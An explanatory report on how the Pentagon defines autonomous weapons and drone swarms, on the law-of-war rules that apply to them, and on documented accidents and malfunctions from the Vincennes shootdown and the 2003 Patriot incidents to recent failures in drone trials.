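# Autonomous Weapons and Drone Swarms: Accidents, Reliability and the Case for Restraint

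## What counts as an autonomous weapon and as a drone swarm

An autonomous weapon system picks out and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. Such weapons are older than the present wave of AI. Warships carry guns that can work this way against incoming missiles, and since the early 1990s Israel has had a drone, the Harpy, that homes in on radar transmitters by itself. Small drones with commercial computer chips can now do something similar with vehicles. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange data and divide a task among themselves. It may or may not choose its own targets, so not every swarm is an autonomous weapon, though people often mention the two together.

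Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons for well over a decade, mostly in meetings under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but they still do not agree on what the term covers. According to a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that disagreement is a large part of why the talks have moved so slowly.

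### The Pentagon's definition

Much of the debate borrows its terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition dates from the directive's first version, in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon kept it in the new one. The 2012 text said "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, but dropping "human" didn't change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition applies only to the Pentagon, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has had an active part in American drone strikes, as Human Rights Watch also noted.

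The glossary does not define "activated", but in the ordinary sense it means that a person has launched the weapon or switched it to automatic. An autonomous weapon in this sense does not start a fight on its own. To "engage" is to use force. The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as deadly force, so a jammer that finds and jams its own targets could qualify.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "select". The glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A specific group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or a particular model of tank. So a commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley has chosen a type of target and a place, but under the Pentagon's definition she has not selected a target. If the drone then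 finds a tank and hits it, the drone has selected the target.

A weapon that can complete an attack "without further intervention" is autonomous, even if somebody is watching and able to stop it. Operator-supervised weapons, which let people end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, therefore count as autonomous, though they are easily mistaken for an intermediate category.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The US Department of Defense still allows it to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end. Automatic target recognition (software that classifies what a sensor detects as a target or not) does not make a weapon autonomous, as long as a person still decides which of the detected objects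 to attack.

The two definitions overlap, because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend. Read literally, both cover the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Just Security describes it as able to run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. The directive's approval rules resolve the overlap by intention, treating a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. That seems workable for a bureaucracy, but it also means that an army can move a weapon from one category to the other by changing its orders, with no visible change to the weapon.

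Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The directive doesn't use these phrases, which are looser because they don't specify which decision the person makes. Someone described as "in the loop" may choose the target, approve one proposed by software, or merely keep the drone in the air. The phrases also don't specify when the person must be involved. If an officer sets the search area and target type an hour before the strike and then does nothing more, one observer will call her out of the loop and another will say she was in it because she set those limits.

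### Hard cases

The directive does not apply to mines, and its text leaves open whether a landmine would otherwise fit the definition. Once armed, a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, with no operator involved, but it is doubtful that it "selects" a target. A pressure plate reacts to weight and does not identify anything in the normal sense, though a sea mine that explodes only at the sound of a certain kind of ship comes closer to doing so. Mines have their own treaties and policies, which is probably why the Pentagon left them out, so the exclusion is weak evidence that they are a different kind of thing.

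Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on, and nobody confirms the target at that moment. The US Department of Defense still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets the operator chose. The classification therefore depends on probability and on how the crew uses the missile. By this reasoning, a crew that fired the same missile at a stretch of sea where there might be an enemy ship would be using an autonomous weapon.

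A ship's close-in gun uses radar and rapid fire to shoot down missiles seconds before they hit. In automatic mode it fairly clearly meets the definition, because the crew has not chosen the individual missile and has no time to. If the crew can stop the gun, it is operator-supervised. The directive does not mention these guns, but they seem to fit its description of supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. Such weapons are exempt from the extra approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. So the Pentagon accepts some autonomous weapons as routine, at least when they defend people and shoot at objects.

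The Harpy, an offensive counterpart, is a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can circle over an area before it strikes. It detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the qualifier is fair because the classification depends on how the crew uses it. If the crew sends it to patrol an area and attack any radar that starts transmitting, the crew has chosen a class of target and the drone selects the specific radar. If the crew aims it at a single radar they have already located, it is much more like the homing missile. Either way, weapons that meet or arguably meet the Pentagon's definition have existed for more than thirty years, and a ban on "autonomous weapons" in that sense would cover some equipment that armies already own.

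Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a target after losing the radio link, though by Just Security's account a pilot still flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and the software only steers. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the target. The category is based on who chose the target and doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the attack, so a semi-autonomous drone in its last seconds may be harder to stop than a supervised autonomous gun.

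The Swedish ALMA test of January 2026 raises most of these difficulties. ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) is a programme built around a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, with AI from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. People had set the mission's limits beforehand and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe.

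Press reports described this differently. The Tom's Hardware headline says the drones "require no human input", while the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Both descriptions are defensible because the human input came before the flight. Tom's Hardware also reports that the mission did not need a radio link, though a standby pilot could do little without one.

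Under the directive, the drone was fairly clearly an autonomous weapon, because people had set it to engage a type of target, an armoured engineering vehicle, and the software chose the individual vehicle. It was also operator-supervised, since a pilot could step in. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* supports this reading, as it describes onboard logic that selects targets according to mission requirements and live data from the surroundings. The case is less clear if the test range held only one such vehicle, because naming the type would then identify the individual.

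Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a related Swedish demonstration that shows more clearly how such a ranking works. The drone searched for three kinds of military vehicle. A small onboard vision model labelled objects in the camera footage, and a second step calculated the ground position of each sighting. A weighted formula then scored all current sightings, and the highest-scoring one became the target. The list kept updating, so the drone could switch in mid-flight to a new sighting with a higher score, with no operator involved. People set the scoring criteria in advance, but the software used them to select the particular vehicle. Nearly all public information about both demonstrations comes from the companies. It is good evidence of what the software is built to do but poor evidence of how often it picks correctly. Neither demonstration had led to a NATO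 purchase order by September 2026.

### Proposals to redraw the line

The definitions may change. On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text by the time you read this.

The boldest suggestion for the update comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the existing definition describes a function, selecting and engaging targets, and does not mention hardware, but that in practice people still apply it to the drone itself. Modern armies run their drones through software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and could soon determine what to strike and when. If that software tells a simple drone to hit a certain truck,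 the drone has not selected the target, so on the usual reading no autonomous weapon was involved, even though no person chose the truck. CSIS would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any "agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as the software that commands one.

The diagnosis seems right, because the directive exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", and an office might well classify a targeting program that way. CSIS's proposed solution is less clear, because its definition and the explanation that follows differ in scope. The definition keeps the test of whether a system selects and engages targets. The explanation would cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which might include a program that sorts satellite photographs or plans fuel deliveries. Such a broad rule would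 be hard to apply rigorously. The narrower version avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide when a program that *recommends* targets to a busy officer has in effect selected them.

Just Security argues for smaller changes, mainly to the term "specific target group". In its example, aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a person's choice of a visible group has become a search for a type of vehicle in an area, which is what autonomous weapons do. If the drones then hit something they should not have, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The 2023 text does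 not settle this. Limiting how far a group may move, and how much time may pass, before someone must select it again would partly solve the problem, though Just Security asks only that the Pentagon clarify the edge cases.

The article also recommends that the Pentagon clarify where AI systems that plan operations and advise commanders belong. It acknowledges that autonomy may come to reside more in a network of connected machines than in any single weapon. CSIS has a similar concern, so the two proposals differ more in how much text they would rewrite than in the problem they identify. A drafter could adopt both by defining the target group and stating that software that selects targets counts as part of the weapon system.

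### What makes a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a drone swarm, and manufacturers use the term loosely. A group of drones can usefully be called a swarm if the drones exchange data and divide a task among themselves, so that what one drone does depends on what the others have seen or done.

A group of drones is a swarm only if the drones respond to one another. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are separate weapons, and if one pilot finds an empty trench, the other drones carry on as before. Resilience Media, a defence trade publication, reports that lone operators in Ukraine still mostly fly small attack drones one at a time, and contrasts this with a demonstration in which drones from several makers acted on shared mission logic. The usual pre-programmed light show is not a swarm either, even though its hundreds of drones look perfectly coordinated, because each drone flies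 a timed path that a computer worked out before take-off. If one drops out, the others do not move to fill the gap.

Real systems often fall in between. In the Swedish demonstration with the scoring formula, other drones could read the drone's record of sightings whenever a radio link allowed. Scaleout presents dividing search areas and handing over targets as the next step, so the drones could communicate but did not yet share much of the tasking. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that, in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator gave three drones their objectives and authorised the use of their warheads, and the drones then flew to three separate targets and struck them. Having one person handle three drones saves labour, but the drones were a swarm only if they also coordinated among themselves.

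Swarming and autonomy are separate properties. If a person chose each of the three targets in the Florida test, the weapons were semi-autonomous, however many flew at once. The ALMA drone was autonomous even though it flew alone. A large swarm still puts pressure on the people in charge of it, because nobody can approve targets one by one for several hundred drones in a few minutes.

### Three rules of the law of war

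People who use weapons of any category have to obey the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. The directive repeats that duty but leaves the rules themselves to other documents. The fullest treaty text of those rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts the core of the rules below as binding custom.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which are attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective or that use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Distinction is hard for a machine because a person's status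 often depends on conduct rather than appearance, and someone carrying a rifle may be a farmer guarding his goats.

Proportionality applies after distinction, when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so whether the attack is lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably know at the time, not on how things turned out. The rule has no numerical limit. Ten civilian deaths might be lawful in an attack on a headquarters and plainly unlawful in an attack on a single parked truck, and the truck's military value can change within the hour as the battle moves. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers breaches of both rules: force against people or objects that the commander did not mean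 to attack, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows.

Precautions are the steps that the law requires of an attacker before and during an attack. Those who plan it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the duty is lighter for a crew with four seconds to stop a missile than for a staff with a week to plan a raid. The duty to cancel depends on someone being able to notice the change and act on it. If a weapon selects its own targets while out of radio contact, there may be no one able to do so after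 launch.

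## When automated weapons have attacked the wrong target

The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target and excessive collateral damage, whatever the cause. A weapon can hit the wrong target even when every part of it works, and a malfunction may keep it from hitting anything.

The US Department of Defense directive lists the causes in a separate entry for "failure", which roughly means that a system loses a function or doesn't perform as intended. They include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. An enemy can also cause failures through cyber-attacks, tampering with the supply chain, jamming, decoys, and spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false signals. The last cause listed is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which could cover almost anything else. The directive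 aims to keep unintended engagements at an acceptable level rather than at zero, since only a weapon that never fires is sure to avoid them all.

Few accidents have had a public inquiry detailed enough to distinguish what the machine did from what the crew did. The three best documented are shootdowns by American air-defence crews, one in 1988 and two in 2003.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

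On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, shows them to the crew and can automate much of the sequence up to firing. That morning, however, crew members misidentified the aircraft, the captain decided to shoot, and others pressed the keys to fire.

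The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the operations room. Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, and headed towards the ship. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

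The crew made two large mistakes. One involved identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship or battery sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner answered with a type of code that any aircraft can send. But the operator's set accepted replies only from a chosen patch of sky, and the patch did not follow the aircraft automatically. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the set then received a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. This reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and travelled unusually far because of the atmospheric conditions that day. The operator attributed it to the airliner and announced that the plane was an F-14.

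The other mistake concerned altitude. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker would. The ship's recordings showed it climbing steadily through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these recollections to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

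Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty consulted two Navy medical specialists about the misreading, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which men already convinced that a fighter was attacking them unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. He also considered it possible that the petty officer had read out the range, which was shrinking, and that his listeners had mistaken it for the altitude.

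His superiors disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since the aircraft was still closing on the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. Both were guessing at what the captain had been thinking. Crowe had also given the public the first account of the shootdown, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists its errors. He had said the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying faster than 500 miles an hour, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and slower.

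Nobody lost their career over the accident. Crist censured the officer who had passed on the altitude reports without checking his console, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon instead announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

The big screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and the smaller consoles gave it as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces this to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, argued for an indicator of altitude change and lost. Without one, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves from readings taken at different moments. Jaffe recalls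 that the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours. His memories are decades old and he has an interest in having been right, but Crowe asked for much the same indicator after the accident.

Another theory would shift more of the blame to the machine. Ding reports a reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Dotterway, in which Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, a number that a nearby American frigate had entered. The system then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have got the altitude of the descending Navy plane, which would explain why more than one man reported a descent. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two tracks shared the number 4131 in the relevant minutes, but his finding doesn't address the reuse of 4474, on which the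 theory depends. The theory remains possible but unproven, and Ding treats it as conditional.

On the Vincennes, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and speed and the crew made the mistakes, but Aegis might still have shot the airliner down if the crew had left it in charge. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Without their mistakes, the crew would still have listed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Whether an automatic mode would have fired depends on the rule written for unidentified aircraft that approach and don't answer.

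### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the system misidentified its targets and the crews trusted its identifications. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, a control station with a small crew, and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. During the invasion of Iraq it was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

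Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado had just begun its descent toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

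The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors, and several of them had to coincide:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they drew on missiles from all over the world and not on the ones Iraq had. A Tornado descending to land could meet them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
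- The coalition's aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code as a backup, but the battery didn't have those codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its own direct links to headquarters. It has nothing to do with automatic firing.
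- The Army had taught its crews to react quickly and to trust the system.

The first of these fits the Pentagon's list of causes badly. The software applied the criteria exactly as written, so this was not a coding error. Somebody had chosen criteria that suited a different war. On the last point, the board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been the wrong choice if the Tornado had been a missile.

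US Central Command's inquiry criticized the system less than the British board did. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

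After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before firing. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This arrangement failed on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the accidents.

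By his account, electromagnetic interference first produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding adds that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge at battalion level wanted to be prepared in case he decided to shoot, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile was a newer type with its own seeker, which switches on near the expected target. There was no ballistic missile there, and it hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Register (2004) reported that he was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

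Of the accidents in this section whose sequence of events is established, this one comes closest to an autonomous weapon killing the wrong person. No human chose the F/A-18 as a target or knew it was involved, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit. An officer's order led to the launch, but he thought he was giving a different order. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias, since the officer and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

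### How often Patriot was wrong

Counts of Patriot friendly fire often include another incident. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding includes this incident and counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 Patriot engagements, while Hawley counts two among 11. Hawley's figure is better for judging the Patriot, because the pilot fired in the F-16 incident. It also matches the count by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which recorded shots at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft.

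So nearly one in five of the targets Patriot fired at was friendly. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the two wrong shots amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate per aircraft in range was higher. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one, which means even a very rare misclassification can make a large share of the shots wrong. The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot was confirmed to have intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably intercepted the ninth, and none of them did any damage.

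The board blamed the accidents on three shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The different air-defence systems shared much less data than planners assumed, which left a battery "very much alone". Batteries also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted more operator control. It also warned that there was often not enough data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

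A 2003 Army briefing had already reached similar conclusions. It advised crews to run the Patriot system manually and acknowledged that past exercises had shown the weakness in identification, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### Why the crews trusted the machine

Hawley's explanation begins with Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Little else would have been flying there, and a wrong shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets, where the same logic becomes "brittle", meaning that it handles clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. The Army understood this at first and instructed crews to stay out of automatic mode against ordinary air threats. In the 1991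 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to manage each step. They seemed to do well and came home trusting the automatic mode. In the following years, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

The console operators' job had become monitoring, which people do badly. An Army general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Part of this problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Hawley also argues that an operator who has only watched a system lacks the practice and the overall picture needed to take over from it in a minute. He concludes that a supervised system with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automatic.

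Hawley had described these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. By his own account, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything. He says the Army then changed its training to include such incidents and encouraged crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar errors kept appearing in operational tests of new software whenever events departed from the script.

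Ding thinks the decisive errors come earlier, when contractors write the software. Under the "waterfall" method, the military fixes its requirements first and the contractor builds to them, so operators can properly examine the software only at the end, when changes are slow and expensive. He cites evidence that testers had already noticed Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault stayed in the software and the training didn't cover it. He thinks better crews could have done little in the time they had. Hawley also criticises the waterfall method, so he and Ding differ mainly over how much training can achieve. The British finding about waiting is some evidence for the value of training, at least for the Tornado.

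Ding's broader theory is harder to confirm. He examines three accidents involving waterfall software and one success, the 2021 Kabul airlift, which used software that an Air Force team developed in close contact with its users. But planning an airlift is very different from shooting at aircraft, and the military used a waterfall process for much of its software, including software that never killed anyone by mistake. The cases show that the process can leave known faults in place, but we can't tell from them how much more dangerous it is than the alternatives.

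Patriot has also failed to fire when it should have. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists had already written a patch, but nobody treated it as urgent because nobody expected crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. The Pentagon's term does not cover failures to engage, but this one shows why an air-defence commander can't simply tell everyone to hesitate. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That would have been a serious problem if more Iraqi missiles had come, because getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile's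 flight allows.

### Two cases with less behind them

In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen others. Early press reports blamed a computer fault, and the accident still appears in lists of killings by robots, but South African officials spoke of a mechanical failure. The accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in either case. If a part broke and the barrels swung round while the gun was firing, the gun did not select a target, and the accident belongs with other failures of heavy machinery. A software fault would make it more relevant, but that would still be a fault in aiming and firing, not necessarily in identifying a target.

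The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. In a 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya named it among the weapons that had pursued retreating forces there in 2020, and said it was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or attribute any particular death to one, although headlines soon announced the first killing by an autonomous drone. Operators could have flown every strike by hand even if the weapon was programmed as the panel described. And even if a Kargu-2 did attack on its own, the targets the panel described were fighters, so nothing in the report suggests that it hit the wrong ones.

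### From air defence to attack drones

In the three American shootdowns, people were at the controls and could have stopped the attack, but they had minutes or less to decide and were mistaken about what they were shooting at. In each case, someone had earlier pointed out a weakness that contributed to the shootdown. These warnings may be weaker evidence than they seem, because engineers and testers raise many concerns and investigators look for the ones that came true.

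The sample is also narrow. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, covers Iran Air 655, the Patriot incidents and two more airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. All were aircraft shot down by air-defence missiles. Such cases get thorough inquiries because governments have to explain the loss of an airliner or an allied jet, and because the control station survives with its recordings and crew. A one-way drone destroys itself, so if it hits the wrong truck there may be no recording to review and nobody to question. Reports of wrong-target strikes from a war in progress usually identify who was hit but seldom describe what the software did.

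The technical problem is also different. An air-defence radar searches for fast objects against a mostly empty sky, and friendly aircraft carry transponders, though these sometimes fail. A drone hunting vehicles has to pick them out of camera images of roads, trees, smoke and farm machinery, and civilian vans carry no transponders to identify them. Patriot's engineers wrote down its criteria, so the British board could later see that they were too broad. An image classifier, like the one in the Swedish demonstration, is trained on examples, and there may be no written rule to inspect. However, an attack drone rarely has to act as quickly as a crew with a missile coming at it. It can often circle again or give up the attack, though this may mean missing the target. For these reasons, the air-defence record can't be used to estimate how often AI-guided drones will err, or even whether they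 will err more or less often than Patriot did.

The findings about people carry over better. Ding seems right that military AI will still be software, mostly bought from contractors and given to crews who had little say in it. Hawley's account of bored and undertrained supervisors should also apply to anyone supervising a dozen drones from a screen. That account is less useful once a drone loses its radio link, because then it has no supervisor.

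## How drone swarms and unmanned vehicles fail

In most publicly reported failures of unmanned vehicles, the vehicle stopped, crashed or ran into something, and no weapon hit the wrong target. These failures matter for autonomous weapons because armed drones depend on similar software, and a fault that stops one vehicle can stop every other vehicle with the same software.

### Failures in trials

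In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the first on its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it that August. The collision was apparently the first prominent accident in which one drone vessel hit another, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

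Weeks earlier, in another Navy test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

The full Reuters story, which TRT World republished, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. It is still plausible, because when one company's systems run the boat and another company's software sets its course, the boat can stop or speed up at the wrong moment even if both work as intended.

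After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The office gave no public reason, so the pause is weak evidence about who was at fault. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. Meanwhile, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month for the Navy, so any design fault could already have been in many of them.

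An earlier Navy exercise, in May 2025, came closer to a fleet-wide failure. The Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. Idling was meant to be safe, but the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Wall Street Journal disclosed the episode that November. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a passage in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

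In January 2025, Anduril's Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, crashed during US Army training in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem, according to DroneXL (2025). In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in separate US Air Force tests, one of them after falling about 2.4 kilometres, Reuters reported.

The best-explained crash is that of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter jet that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. It crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flights by 21 May. Any other aircraft with the same software and a similar load would presumably have made the same miscalculation. In a test programme,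 the company can ground the other aircraft while engineers look for the fault, but in a war an air force might launch twenty together before anyone discovered it.

Anduril objects to this kind of list. According to Martin Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company replied that journalists had picked a few anomalies out of thousands of tests a year, and that trials are the right place to find faults. It also said it had fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. The objection is partly fair, because a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. But Anduril published the number of tests without the number of failures, which doesn't give a rate either. Readers can therefore learn from the public record what goes wrong, but almost nothing about how often it happens.

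### What a swarm adds

Reporters have not traced any of these accidents to drones passing one another false information, so the dangers specific to swarms are still mostly inferred from engineering reasoning. They arise because each drone acts on what the others have detected or done, which is also what makes a swarm useful.

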